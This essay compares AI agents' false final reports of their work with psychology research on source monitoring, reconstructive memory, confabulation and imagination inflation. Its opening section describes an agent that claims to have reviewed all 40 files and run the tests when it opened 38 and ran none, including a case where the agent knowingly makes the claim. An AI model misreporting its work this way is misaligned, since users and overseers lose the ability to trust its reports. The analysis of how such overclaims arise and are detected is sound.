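# Human source memory and false reports by AI agents of what they did

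## Agent reports and the memory terms used to study them

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a file reader or a program that runs tests. When it finishes, it usually sends the user a final report, a message describing what it did. Some final reports describe work that never happened. People also give false accounts of their own actions without meaning to deceive anyone, and psychologists have theories and terms for how this happens. How much of this applies to agents depends on what information an agent has when it writes its report.

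Suppose a user asks an agent to review the 40 files of a software project and run its tests. The agent writes a plan that covers all 40 files and the tests, but it opens only 38 files and never runs the tests. In its final report, it writes, "I reviewed all 40 files and ran the test suite."

### How an agent acts, and what records it

A language model only produces text. It acts through software that *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to testing such systems, calls the agent harness. To open a file, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and the file. The harness carries out the request and adds the file's contents to the text the model reads next.

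Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, write this cycle as equations. At step $t$ the agent has a goal $g$ and a belief $b_t$ about an environment whose true state $s_t$ it cannot observe directly. It forms a plan $p_t$, turns the plan into an action $a_t$, receives an observation $o_{t+1}$ and updates its memory $m$:

$$p_t = \Phi(b_t, g) \qquad a_t = E(b_t, p_t) \qquad o_{t+1} = Z(s_{t+1}, b_t, a_t) \qquad m_{t+1} = L_M(m_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$$

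In the last equation, memory includes the agent's actions and their results but not its plan. In working agents, however, a plan that the model has written out stays in the same running text as its calls and their results, so a line like "next, run the tests" can appear a few lines from real tool output.

Anthropic uses "transcript" for the complete log of an attempt at a task, including the model's messages and reasoning. The execution record is narrower and contains only the tool calls and their results. In the example, it holds 38 requests to open a file, 38 results, and no request to run the tests. An overclaim is a statement in the final report that the agent did work which the execution record shows it did not do. The example contains two overclaims. One is close to what the record shows, and the other has no support in it. Benchmarks count overclaims by comparing reports with execution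 records.

Anthropic also distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the world afterwards. A travel agent built on a language model may write "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. A file review is harder to check this way. Opening a file normally changes nothing, so the log of calls may be the only evidence that the agent read it. Anthropic's sketch of a test for a coding agent does check the calls, and requires the agent to have read from a certain folder, edited a file and run the tests. Such a check would catch the missing test run but presumably miss the two unopened files, because it doesn't count how many files the agent read.

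### What the agent has to go on

When an agent reports what it did, it works from its context window. Anthropic's *Context windows* defines this as all the text a model can refer to when it generates a response, and likens it to a "working memory", distinct from the much larger body of text used in training. In the example, the window could hold the user's request, the plan, the model's own reasoning text, the tool calls, their results, and messages already sent to the user ("First 20 files done, tests at the end"). The request, the plan, the message and quite possibly the reasoning mention running the tests, but none of these is evidence that the tests ran.

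The model also has what it learned in training, which is stored in its weights. This includes a script for code review. A script is general knowledge of the steps a familiar activity usually contains, and running the tests is an ordinary step in a code review.

Some of the items in that list are lost before the agent reports, and reasoning text is the most easily lost. By default, OpenAI's models from before GPT-5.6 do not see reasoning from earlier turns. A turn is one user message and everything the agent does in reply. GPT-5.6 models do see earlier reasoning, unless the developer changes the setting or switches to a different model family partway. According to Anthropic's *Context editing*, Opus models from 4.5, Sonnet models from 4.6 and Haiku models from 5.5 keep the reasoning from all turns, and older ones keep only the last turn's. Even the newest models can lose reasoning if a developer's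 software rewrites earlier messages. The service then returns an error unless the developer has agreed to drop the affected reasoning, in which case the model answers without seeing it, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*.

While the agent works through a single request, its reasoning stays in the context window with its tool results, so in the example the loss matters only if the user interrupts. Suppose that at file 38 the agent reasoned, "the last two are generated code, come back to them after the tests", and the user then asked how things were going. On an older model, that note is missing from the next turn, and it may have been the only sign that two files were outstanding. The loss can also help, because the agent can't mistake a plan for a completed action once the plan has left the context window.

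Developers can also have Anthropic's service clear tool results once the input passes a threshold, which is 100,000 tokens by default (a token is a word or part of one). The service removes the oldest results first, replaces them with placeholder text and keeps the three most recent. The calls themselves stay visible by default. An agent that had opened 38 files could then still see all 38 requests but the contents of only three files. The developer's software keeps the full history, so a person checking the agent's report can read results that the agent no longer can.

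Long sessions may lose the calls too. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes compaction as replacing the older turns of a conversation with a summary that the model writes, though developers can keep recent turns word for word. Anthropic's worked example shrinks a session of more than 50 exchanges to one message, which states that the agent "Analyzed 52 files across 3 subdirectories". If the true number were 50, nothing in the new context window would reveal the error. By default, the model is instructed to include completed work, files analysed and next steps in the summary. A good summary of the 40-file job would therefore list two files and the test run as still to do, while a careless one might read "reviewed the project files". Anthropic advises against this form of compaction for tasks that need precise recall of early details.

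OpenAI's counterpart is an encrypted summary that, according to OpenAI's compaction guide, carries forward "key prior state and reasoning". It is not meant to be readable by people, so a user cannot check whether the missing test run survived the compression.

Compaction can also remove the labels that show where information came from, which bears on the comparison with people. In an ordinary session, each tool result arrives in a block marked as a tool result, so the context window shows what came from outside the model. In Anthropic's sample, the summary is an ordinary message from the model, with no such labels to separate work done, work intended and facts found in files.

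### Four terms from the psychology of memory

Source monitoring is judging where a remembered item came from. Loterre's *source monitoring*, an entry in a scientific vocabulary, defines it as "making attributions about the origin of subjective experiences". Everyday examples in Johnson and Mitchell's encyclopedia article *Source Monitoring* include people deciding whether they read a story in a tabloid or a news magazine, and whether they took their medication or just thought about taking it. Errors can be harmless, as when someone tells a joke to the person who told it to them. For the agent, the remembered item is "the tests", which could have come from the user's request, the plan, or the output of a test program.

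The medication case involves reality monitoring, a kind of source monitoring that Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye named in 1981. Arnould, in *reality monitoring*, quotes the definition that Johnson and two colleagues gave in 1993: "discriminating memories of internally generated information from memories of externally derived information". This means separating what one perceived from what one imagined or thought. An agent's plan and reasoning are internally generated, and its tool results come from outside. Tool calls fall in between, because the model writes them just as it writes its plans, but a result follows each call. An agent that reported the test run because the plan listed it would be making something very like a reality monitoring error.

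The comparison with human memory is weaker while an agent's context window is intact, because the window's contents are labelled by source. According to the source monitoring framework, the leading theory of how people judge where their memories came from, human memories carry no labels that directly specify their source, as *Monitoring what is real* puts it, and people have to infer it from other features. After compaction, the agent loses the labels for the older part of the session.

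Reconstructive memory is the view that remembering rebuilds an event from partial traces and general knowledge instead of replaying a stored copy. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett, its best-known early proponent, worked with stories and drawings. The review *State-Dependent Memory* describes construction during both storage and recall. People store an interpretation of what they met, and when they recall it they elaborate the stored fragments with world knowledge, without noticing that they do. Construction can also occur at two points in a compacted session, first when the model writes a selective summary and again when it builds a final report from that summary. If the summary reads "reviewed the project files" and the usual script for code review includes a test run, the model could easily add a test run to its report.

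Confabulation is a false account that someone gives without intending to deceive and without knowing that it is false. The term comes from clinical work, where *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* defines it as "the generation of false memories without intention to deceive". Philosophers have extended it to healthy people's explanations of their own choices. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, argues that the central fault is poor grounding and that falsity is secondary, because a person without access to the evidence may still be right by accident. *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* agrees, because a single confabulatory process can produce a true or a false result. In the example, "all tests pass" might have been true by luck if the agent had added it, but "I ran the test suite" could not have been. An overclaim is false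 by definition, so the narrower sense of confabulation, which requires falsity, is enough for final reports.

The other two conditions are harder to establish. An execution record can show that the tests never ran, but it is not evidence about intent or awareness, and it is unclear what would count as awareness in a language model. Calling an agent's overclaim confabulation is therefore a hypothesis about its cause. The more common term in AI research, hallucination, implies less. Lin and colleagues apply it to fictitious or erroneous operations at any stage of the agent's cycle, from planning to memory to communication, so it also covers misunderstanding the user's goal.

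### Four routes to one false sentence

An AI agent might write "I reviewed all 40 files and ran the test suite" for at least four different reasons, and the wording would be the same in each case. Only some of those reasons resemble an error of human memory.

The record may be gone. Compaction may have come after file 38 and left only a vague summary, so that the agent wrote its report from the summary, the request and its general knowledge of code reviews. This is the closest parallel to a person who has forgotten an event and unknowingly reconstructs it, but a person usually cannot go back to the event, whereas an agent that still has its tools can reopen the files and run the tests. If the service cleared only the old tool results, all 38 calls were still in the window, so a lost record does not explain the claim of 40.

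An agent may also fail to consult a record that is present in its context window. A model can draw on anything in its window, so "not consulted" here means that the record had no effect on the claim, and a different log in its place would have led to the same report. Johnson and Mitchell note that people, similarly, often judge the source of a memory quickly and without deliberation, and take more care when a mistake would have serious consequences. But the agent's record stays legible, unlike a fading memory, so a better comparison may be an employee who signs a checklist without looking at the logbook next to it. The length of the context may contribute, since Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the window fills.

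Misreading the record is another kind of error. The agent might mistake a directory listing of 40 names for a list of 40 files it had opened, which is closer to a slip in reading than to one in remembering. Or one of the 38 files might be a saved log of last month's test run, ending in a line that every test passed, and the agent might take that line for the result of its own run. That would be a full source monitoring error, because the agent has attributed a real item from outside to the wrong event. *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* likens misremembering to illusion and confabulation to hallucination. By that analogy, misreading a record is like an illusion, because the false claim starts from something real.

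Finally, the agent may make the false claim despite the record. Its reasoning might include "tests not run, but the user expects a finished review", and it then makes the claim anyway. This is not a memory failure. Bortolotti likewise holds that people who report what they know to be untrue are lying, not confabulating. An agent may also make false reports without intending to deceive. If training rewarded reports of success without comparing them with what the model had done, the model may have learned to write such reports regardless of what its context window contains. This learned misreporting can look just like a failure to consult the record, because in both cases the record doesn't affect the claim.

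A follow-up question can help explain why an agent's report was false. If someone asks the agent, in the same context window, which files it opened and which command ran the tests, it may correctly answer that it opened 38 files and ran no test command. That answer rules out a lost record and makes a misreading unlikely, but it does not show whether the agent neglected the record or knowingly contradicted it. The agent's reasoning text from the time of the report might show which, if it was kept.

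## Theories of how people rebuild memories and judge their source

An agent's developer can check the execution record to see whether the tests ran. Someone on a train who wonders whether they locked the front door has no such record and must rely on what comes to mind. Theories of memory have to explain where that material comes from and how people decide whether it means they locked the door.

### Reconstruction, and the worry it raised

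Frederic Bartlett's *Remembering* (1932) is mostly about where the material people use to rebuild memories comes from. Bartlett had English readers retell a Native American folk tale, "The War of the Ghosts", several times over long intervals. Their versions became shorter and more conventional, and familiar details replaced unfamiliar ones. For example, canoes became boats. Miller and Wolford (1999) trace formal demonstrations of memory distortion back at least as far as this book.

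People can understand even a single sentence by adding its likely consequence, then later remember the addition as something they heard. The encyclopedia article *Source Monitoring* describes a 1973 experiment by Marcia Johnson, John Bransford and a colleague in which people heard that a man dropped a delicate glass pitcher and often remembered hearing that he broke it.

If people add material whenever they understand something, it is puzzling that they are right so often. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Presidential Column*, Johnson recalls wondering what keeps people from "careening into a dysfunctional land of fabrication". That question led to her work with Carol Raye on reality monitoring.

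### How people judge where a memory came from

Johnson and Raye proposed in 1981 that memories of perceived events contain, on average, more sensory detail, such as colour or pitch, and more context, such as place and time, than memories of things a person imagined or thought. Memories of imagined or thought things contain more traces of the mental work that produced them, which Johnson and Raye called cognitive operations. So a person who remembers the click of the lock and a cold key probably locked the door, while a person who remembers only thinking "lock up, then take the bins out" probably just planned to. To judge where a memory came from, people may weigh these cues and add them up, or compare the memory with earlier ones whose origin they know.

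These differences hold only on average. Some dreams are more vivid than some waking events, so even careful people will make mistakes. People also treat a missing feature as evidence. Many believe they would remember coming up with something themselves, so when an item seems familiar but they recall no effort in producing it, they attribute it to the outside world. Researchers call this the "it had to be you" effect.

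In 1993 Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay extended the account to sources of every kind. Their paper, also titled *Source Monitoring*, discusses eyewitness testimony and cryptomnesia, in which people mistake a remembered idea for a new one of their own. The framework covers three kinds of judgment. External source monitoring distinguishes between outside sources, as when someone tries to remember whether Chris or Alex told a joke. Internal source monitoring distinguishes between things that came from the person, such as what they said aloud and what they only thought. The third kind is reality monitoring, as in the 1981 account.

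The question "Did I do it or only plan it?" has features of both internal source monitoring and reality monitoring. *Monitoring what is real* classifies a test of telling performed actions from imagined ones as internal source monitoring, presumably because the person is the origin of both. But performing an action produces sights, sounds and sensations of movement that planning it does not, and someone who relies on memories of these is doing much the same thing as in reality monitoring.

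Slower reasoning can overrule a quick judgment about source. *Source Monitoring* gives the example of someone who vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, then rejects the memory after recalling that Frank was out of town. Similar reasoning can raise confidence in a memory, as when someone finds a train ticket in a coat pocket. Even quick judgments about source take longer than simple recognition. When experimenters make people answer at set moments, people can tell that an item is old before they can tell whether they saw it or imagined it.

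The experiment in *Monitoring what is real* tested whether sources are harder to tell apart when they are more alike. Its 45 participants studied familiar word pairs on a screen or through headphones. For some pairs they were given both words, and for others they had to supply the second ("Laurel and …"). They then said each pair, either aloud or silently. Because participants said all the words, the researchers expected self-supplied words to be more like words they had heard than words they had read. Source judgments were indeed less accurate for pairs presented through headphones. Participants recognised self-supplied words better than presented ones (89.8% against 82.8%), but they still tended to credit their own words to the experiment more often than they credited the experiment's words to themselves.

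### Verbatim and gist memory

Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd's fuzzy-trace theory focuses on what people store. It holds that people store two traces of an event in parallel, a verbatim trace of its exact details and a gist trace of its meaning, and that the verbatim trace usually fades sooner. *Fuzzy-Trace Theory and False Memory* uses this distinction to explain false memories ranging from word-list errors in the laboratory to mistaken memories of traumatic events.

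The two theories explain the word-list errors differently. People who hear "thread", "haystack", "sharp" and related words often falsely remember hearing "needle". According to the source monitoring framework, they probably thought of "needle" while listening and later mistook the thought for a spoken word. According to fuzzy-trace theory, "needle" matches the gist of the list, so it can seem familiar even to someone who never thought of it.

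This also predicts that people will find it harder over time to tell what they planned from what they did. A plan to post a letter and the act of posting it have nearly the same gist and differ only in verbatim detail. As that detail fades, the person still firmly remembers that the letter and the postbox belong together, but has little memory of whether they posted the letter. According to *The distinctions of false and fuzzy memories* (1998), the theory is better suited to errors that preserve gist, and explains false memories less well when they come from someone else's suggestion.

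Researchers can draw on more than one theory, as Dodson and Schacter (2002) do in their constructive memory framework. It covers errors at encoding, when people form a memory, and at retrieval, when they recall it. Bartlett's work explains why the wrong content tends to be plausible, fuzzy-trace theory explains why it lasts, and the source monitoring framework explains why people believe it happened.

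### A signal detection model of "did I do it?"

Signal detection theory models this judgment by assuming that each memory gives some amount of evidence that the person performed the act. For acts the person only planned, this evidence follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For acts the person performed, it follows a normal distribution with the same standard deviation but a higher mean, $d'$. The distributions overlap because some plans are vivid and some actions leave weak memories. The person answers "I did it" whenever the evidence exceeds a cut-off, $\lambda$.

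Let $H$ be the rate of "I did it" answers for performed acts and $F$ the rate for acts the person only planned. If $z$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, then $z(H) = d' - \lambda$ and $z(F) = -\lambda$. Subtracting one from the other removes the cut-off:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

The criterion $c$ is the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between the two distributions, $\lambda - d'/2$, which comes to

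$$c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

A higher $d'$ means the person is better at telling acts from plans. A negative $c$ means they say "I did it" readily, and a positive $c$ means they want more evidence before saying so.

In an invented example, Ana had 100 errands last month. She did 50 and only planned the other 50. When asked about each errand, she says she did 45 of the ones she did and 15 of the ones she only planned. When her manager warns her that false claims will cost money, she claims 35 of the ones she did and 5 of the ones she only planned. Ben, who had a similar list, claims 35 of the ones he did and 15 of the ones he only planned.

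| | $H$ | $F$ | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, relaxed | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| Ana, after the warning | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| Ben | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.05 | 0.00 |

The warning did not improve Ana's memory. She makes 20 mistakes with or without it, but after the warning most of them are errands she did and no longer claims. Ben makes as many false claims as Ana did before the warning, but his memory is worse than hers. If he tightened his criterion until he made only 5 false claims, he could claim only about 20 of the 50 errands he really did.

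Miller and Wolford discuss whether criteria play a similar part in false memories. If someone wrongly says "needle" was on the list, part of the reason may be that they require less evidence for words that fit the list's theme. We cannot tell from the formulas alone, because lowering the cut-off has exactly the same effect on $H$ and $F$ as raising the strength of every memory by the same amount. A change in $c$ may therefore come from the memories as well as from the person's standards.

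Rates of exactly 0 or 1 also need a correction, because they make $z$ infinite. A common fix is to add half a response to the relevant count.

### Tests on perception

People can also have trouble telling what they are seeing from what they are imagining, because both use much of the same brain machinery. *The Generative Adversarial Brain* uses "reality testing" for making this distinction during perception and "reality monitoring" for making it in memory. Perception is easier to study precisely than memory because the experimenter controls what is on the screen.

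Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, asked people online to imagine a pattern of tilted stripes while they watched flickering noise. On the tenth and last trial, a faint real pattern appeared without warning, tilted either the way the person was imagining or the other way. Each person had only one such trial, because people who know that real patterns may appear start looking for them.

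The experiment compared three models. In each, a person judges a signal $P$ and calls it real if it exceeds a "reality threshold". Let $X$ be the signal from the screen, $V$ the signal from imagery and $\alpha$ a weight. If seeing and imagining stay separate, $P = X$, so imagining the pattern shown on the screen should make no difference. If the brain discounts whatever it is deliberately imagining, $P = \alpha X - V$, so imagining the pattern should make the one on the screen seem less real. If the signals mix, $P = V + \alpha X$, so imagining the pattern should make the one on the screen seem more real.

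When the real pattern matched the imagined one, 41% of people judged it real, compared with 25% when it did not match. Among people shown a matching pattern, those who judged it real rated their imagery as more vivid than those who did not (3.12 against 2.16 on a five-point scale). Only mixing predicts both results. In a second experiment, the researchers showed people no real pattern and kept recruiting until 40 had reported one, which took 339 usable participants. Those 40 had more vivid imagery on that trial than the rest.

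These results fit Johnson and Raye's idea that people infer whether an experience is real from its quality, with no separate tag marking it as real. However, Dijkstra and Fleming excluded 128 of the first experiment's 400 participants, most often because those participants could not reliably see the pattern. They also did not preregister the modelling (publicly fix it in advance), and seeing faint stripes is very different from remembering an errand.

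Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024), in *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, then measured sensitivity ($d'$) and criterion ($c$) over many trials. When people imagined the pattern they were looking for, their criterion fell and their sensitivity stayed about the same. Their confidence shifted with the criterion, so they were no less sure of the reports that imagery had encouraged. At the end, participants showed some awareness that imagining had affected their answers in general, but this awareness was unrelated to their insight on individual trials. Asking people how sure they are would therefore do little to catch such errors.

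In 2025 Dijkstra's group used brain scans to look for the signal. Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality* reports that activity in the fusiform gyrus, a region near the temples, predicted whether people thought a pattern was real, even when they had only imagined it. The anterior insula appears to compare that activity with a threshold. Nobody has yet shown that stimulating the fusiform gyrus makes things seem more or less real. Dijkstra expects plausibility to matter too, since a very vivid pink elephant would probably still not seem real.

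By 2026 the group had moved away from relying on strength alone. In *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026) point out that some tasks need rich imagery, such as deciding whether a new food would taste good, so sensory richness cannot be a perfect sign of reality. Deliberate control is also an imperfect cue, because some images come to mind involuntarily and people also direct their attention while perceiving. They conclude that the brain must weigh several cues flexibly, which is close to what Johnson and colleagues proposed for memory in 1993.

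In the 2025 study *Using visual imagery to manipulate recognition memory for faces*, helpful imagery made people more confident that they recognised someone in a set of faces. They were no better at picking the right face, and their confidence rose just as much when they picked the wrong one.

### Tests on the brain

Brain scans can test whether people use a memory's features to judge its source, as the framework proposes. The most direct evidence is in Mitchell and MacPherson's (2017) review, *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Source Memory*. In one study it covers, the hippocampus and nearby regions re-created patterns of activity from the original event when people remembered its source correctly. When those regions re-created content from the wrong source, people tended to make source errors. A person's judgment thus depends on which features are active, regardless of where they came from.

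Mitchell and MacPherson also cover false memories that borrow real details from a related event. Brain activity did differ between these memories and true ones. The parahippocampal cortex, which seems to handle context, was more active for the false memories, and the hippocampus was more active for the true ones. The researchers suggest that people had retrieved real context that was not properly bound to the item. This explanation is compatible with the framework, which describes binding features together as one of its steps.

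King and Miller (2013), in *Lateral posterior parietal activity during source memory judgments*, looked for brain regions that respond more to perceived events than to imagined ones. Twenty people saw photographs of some objects and imagined others, then returned the next day for a surprise memory test. Parts of the left parietal and prefrontal cortex were more active when people judged that they had seen an object than when they judged that they had imagined it. Participants correctly said "seen" for 48% of the photographed objects and wrongly said it for 21% of the imagined ones. Those averages give a $d'$ of about 0.76 and a $c$ of about 0.43, which indicate weak discrimination and some reluctance to say "seen".

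Imagined events seem to involve the front of the brain more than real ones do. In *Distinct roles for lateral and medial rostral prefrontal cortex in source monitoring*, Turner, Simons and colleagues (2008) found that the outer part of the foremost prefrontal cortex was active both when people recalled which of two lists an item came from and when they recalled whether they had seen or imagined it. The inner part responded more selectively, to imagined items, though King and Miller note that other studies failed to find this selective response. A September 2026 review, *Defining imagination*, describes a similar contrast for whole events, in which regions that handle context respond more to remembered events, and the anterior hippocampus and medial prefrontal cortex respond more to imagined ones.

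Finding such regions does little to test the theory, because almost any theory allows imagined and perceived events to differ somewhere in the brain. Evidence from brain damage is more specific. Mitchell and MacPherson describe patients with damage to both parietal lobes who judged sources as accurately as other people but with less confidence. So the brain can use source information without producing the usual feeling of remembering.

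According to *The Similarity of Brain Activity Associated with True and False Recognition Memory*, how similar brain activity is during true and false recognition depends on whether experimenters group the test items by type or mix them together. This broadly fits the framework, in which people examine different features for different tests. A clear difference between true and false memories in a brain scan may therefore be partly due to the test's design.

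### Is source memory all or nothing?

Signal detection theory assumes that evidence about source comes in degrees. Threshold models assume that a person either recovers the source or learns nothing about it and guesses. (Dijkstra and Fleming's "reality threshold" is a different thing, a cut-off on graded evidence.) Suppose that a person recovers the source of a performed act with probability $p$ and of a planned act with probability $q$, and otherwise guesses "I did it" with probability $g$. Then

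$$H = p + (1-p)g \qquad F = (1-q)g$$

As $g$ changes, the threshold model's plot of $H$ against $F$ is a straight line, while signal detection theory's is a curve. Ana's numbers fit both. With $p$ and $q$ at 0.6, raising $g$ from 0.25 to 0.75 produces exactly her two sets of answers. The models' predictions differ when she is very strict. If she allowed herself one false claim in 50, the threshold model predicts that she would still claim about 31 of the errands she did, while signal detection theory predicts about 20.

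Plots from source memory experiments have tended to fall between the two, as curves flatter than the simplest signal detection model predicts. Supporters of graded evidence reply that people sometimes fail to take in the source at all, and that mixing those trials with the rest flattens the curve. This explanation is reasonable, but it adds another adjustable quantity to the model.

Partial memories are also difficult for a strict all-or-nothing view to explain. Ball and colleagues (2014) examine cases in which people cannot remember an item but still recover contextual details, such as its location, that let them judge its source accurately. A threshold model can allow for this by giving each detail its own threshold, but with enough thresholds it would behave much like a graded model.

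### Can the framework explain any result?

The more serious complaint is that the source monitoring framework can explain almost any result after the fact. Under the framework, people can use many features of a memory, weigh them differently for each task and change their criteria. In *Monitoring what is real*, the researchers had an explanation ready whether speaking aloud made source judgments worse or better. Worse judgments would mean that speaking had made the two sources more alike. Judgments improved, which fit the other explanation, that speaking had added something that told the sources apart.

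The direction of errors also differs between studies. Participants in *Monitoring what is real* mistook their own words for presented ones more often than the reverse. King and Miller's participants showed the opposite pattern, calling 36% of photographed objects imagined but only 21% of imagined objects seen. When they wrongly accepted a new word, they were also more likely to say they had imagined the object. The framework can explain both results. People who had to think up words expect to remember the effort, and people who saw photographs expect to remember the pictures, so they attribute a memory that lacks the expected detail to the other source. This explanation is plausible, but it is much easier to give once the results are known.

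Reyna and Lloyd, in *Theories of false memory in children and adults* (1997), argued more broadly that the research on false memories consistently supported fuzzy-trace theory and that many of the findings challenged source monitoring. Lindsay and Johnson (2000), in *False memories and the source monitoring framework*, defended their account and discussed fuzzy-trace theory's main findings in source monitoring terms. One finding was that people's acceptance of true items can be statistically independent of their acceptance of false ones, which fuzzy-trace theory predicts when the two rest on separate traces. Reyna (2000), in *Fuzzy-trace theory and source monitoring*, replied by weighing both theories against recent data. The underlying problem remained, because explaining a finding after the fact supports a theory less than predicting it does.

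Theories based on strength can become just as loose. The April 2026 article *Imagery* argues that vividness cannot be the only criterion, because people can vividly imagine impossible objects. It redefines "strength" as a combination of vividness, plausibility, controllability and any other property that helps tell imagery from reality. Because this definition includes whatever helps separate the two, strength could hardly fail to do so.

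A better reply is to measure the features of memories before looking at source judgments. Experimenters can ask people to rate how much sensory detail and mental effort each memory contains. They can also commit to models that predict opposite results, as Dijkstra and Fleming's did.

### What the framework forbids

The framework makes several testable predictions if an experimenter fixes the features in advance. When performed and planned acts leave memories with the same features, and the person has nothing else to reason from, they should be unable to tell the two apart ($d' = 0$). Better-than-chance performance would suggest that memories carry source labels, contrary to the framework.

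Making two sources more alike, while people encode them equally well, should not raise $d'$, and neither should dividing people's attention or giving them less time to judge. *Source Monitoring* lists all of these among the conditions that increase errors.

If nothing else about the memory changes, extra sensory detail in the memory of a planned act should make people more likely to say they did it. A reliable drop in $F$ would count against the framework. This is hard to test because imagining something in detail also takes effort, and a memory of that effort is a clue that the act was only imagined. An experimenter would have to measure both the sensory detail and the remembered effort.

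The framework also holds that the same mechanisms produce accurate and mistaken source judgments. Greater hippocampal activity for true memories does not refute this, since a mistaken memory may lack some of the features or bindings of a true one. The claim would be harder to defend if the features active in a person's mind predicted their correct judgments well but did not predict their errors at all.

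## Experiments on mistaking imagined or intended actions for performed ones

The source monitoring framework predicts that people will confuse doing something with imagining or planning it most often when the two leave similar memories. To test this, psychologists have people perform some actions and imagine, watch or only intend others, then ask which ones they performed. People who handled real objects a few minutes earlier usually answer correctly, but people can do little better than chance when the performed and intended actions were both single key presses.

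### Acts performed and acts imagined

Anderson's 1984 paper *Did I do it or did I only imagine doing it?* compared people's memories of tracing a pattern, imagining tracing it and looking at it. People confused real tracing with imagined tracing more than with looking. So imagining the movement made the memory more like a memory of making it, and the confusion did not come only from having seen the pattern before.

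Brandt, Bergström and colleagues (2014), in *Did I turn off the gas?*, used 160 everyday objects. An experimenter took the objects one at a time from a red or a blue box and read out an action for each, such as "Open the book". Participants performed the action with half of the objects and imagined it, without touching anything, with the other half. Some minutes later, each of the 15 participants lay in a brain scanner and looked at photographs of the objects. For 80 objects, they had three and a half seconds to say whether they had performed or imagined the action. For the other 80, they had to say which side of the table the object's box had been on.

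Accuracy was high but not perfect, and it was about the same for performed and imagined actions, though people took longer to decide about the imagined ones. When participants then rated their memories, they reported more tactile detail and less effort for performed actions, but no more visual detail. The tactile and visual results are to be expected, since participants had seen every object but touched only half of them. Participants also reported more inner thoughts and feelings for performed actions, which conflicts with a simple reading of Johnson and Raye's theory, in which imagined events carry more traces of mental activity. However, these thoughts and feelings may have been reactions to the objects, such as amusement at a toy dog, rather than the mental work of imagining. Participants rated their memories after judging the sources, so the judgments may have influenced the ratings.

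The scans also showed more activity in the supplementary motor area, a region involved in planning movements, when people recalled what they had done with an object than when they recalled its location. The inner prefrontal cortex was more active for performed actions than for imagined ones. Turner, Simons and colleagues had found it more active for imagined items than for seen ones, so activity there can't simply mean that a memory was imagined.

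Goff and Roediger (1998), in *Imagination inflation for action events*, studied the effects of repeatedly imagining an action. In the first of three sessions, people heard short statements such as "Break the toothpick". They performed some of the actions, imagined performing others and only heard the rest. In the second session, ten minutes to two weeks later, they imagined actions, some of them new, one, three or five times. In the third, they had to pick out the statements from the first session and say whether they had performed, imagined or only heard each one.

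The more often people had imagined an action in the second session, the more often they said they had performed it in the first. This happened even with actions that had not come up in the first session. A person who claimed to have performed one of those had both placed it in the wrong session and mistaken an imagined action for a performed one. Goff and Roediger considered the results broadly consistent with source monitoring. Each imagining presumably adds detail to the memory, and the person can later take that detail as a sign of having performed the action.

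*Do you remember proposing marriage to the Pepsi machine?* reports the same error outdoors. People on a campus walk performed or imagined familiar and bizarre actions, such as proposing marriage to a Pepsi machine. Another group watched the experimenter perform the actions or imagined the experimenter performing them. Participants took a second walk the next day and a memory test two weeks later. Imagining an action once led people to falsely recall it as performed, whether it was familiar or bizarre. Scripts can't fully explain this, because people's general knowledge of walks doesn't include the bizarre actions. False admissions can have a similar effect. In *Can false denials turn fact into fiction?*, 53% of participants changed their answer from "imagined" to "performed" after making a false admission.

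### Imagined childhood events and regression to the mean

The term "imagination inflation" comes from a 1996 study of childhood memories by Garry and colleagues. They gave 38 students a list of 40 events, such as breaking a window with their hand, and asked them to rate whether each had happened to them before the age of ten, from 1 (definitely did not happen) to 8 (definitely did). Two weeks later, the students imagined four of eight events they had rated as unlikely. The experimenters then pretended to have lost the first questionnaires and had the students fill in new ones. *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood* (Brewin and Andrews, 2016) reports that confidence rose for 34% of the imagined events and 25% of those not imagined.

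The second figure needs explaining too, since the students had done nothing with those events. Garry and colleagues themselves raised the likely reason, which is regression to the mean. Ratings vary a little from one occasion to the next, and an event that gets a very low rating has probably received a lower one than usual. Suppose the average rating over all events is $\mu$, the first and second ratings correlate at $r$, and their mean and spread do not change. An event first rated $x$ will then, on average, receive a second rating of

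$$\mu + r(x - \mu)$$

even if nothing has happened in between. With an average of 4 and a correlation of 0.8, an event first rated 2 should rise by 0.4 points and an event first rated 7 should fall by 0.6.

Pezdek and Eddy tested 43 students and 32 older adults. Participants became more confident that events they had first rated as unlikely had happened, and less confident about events they had first rated as likely. Pezdek and Eddy argued that imagination inflation might be largely regression toward the mean. For the unlikely events, confidence rose by 1.13 points with imagining and by 0.68 without it, and the difference was not statistically significant.

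Garry and colleagues replied that the effect was real. The best argument for this is that regression should raise the control events as much as the imagined ones, because experimenters choose both for their low ratings. Regression can therefore account for the 0.68 points in Pezdek and Eddy's data but not for the other 0.45. Those 0.45 points could still be due to chance, and a single study of 75 people isn't enough to tell.

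Brewin and Andrews collected 19 data sets. Seventeen included a valid test of the effect, and 11 of those found a significant effect. Brewin and Andrews also checked whether regression could explain it. If regression were the main cause, confidence in the control events should generally rise. In the nine data sets that found a significant effect and reported the relevant averages, confidence rose in five and fell in four. They concluded that regression had probably not contributed much.

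Another possibility is that imagining an event helps people recover a true memory of it. Mazzoni and Memon tested this with a medical procedure that doctors had not used in the country where the participants grew up, taking a skin sample from the little finger. Confidence still rose after imagining, but by less than half a point. True memories may have contributed more to the results of the one study with very large effects, by Sharman and Barnier, where average confidence in imagined events rose from about 2 to 5.5. Some of its events were vague, such as giving someone a gift for no special reason, which most people have probably done.

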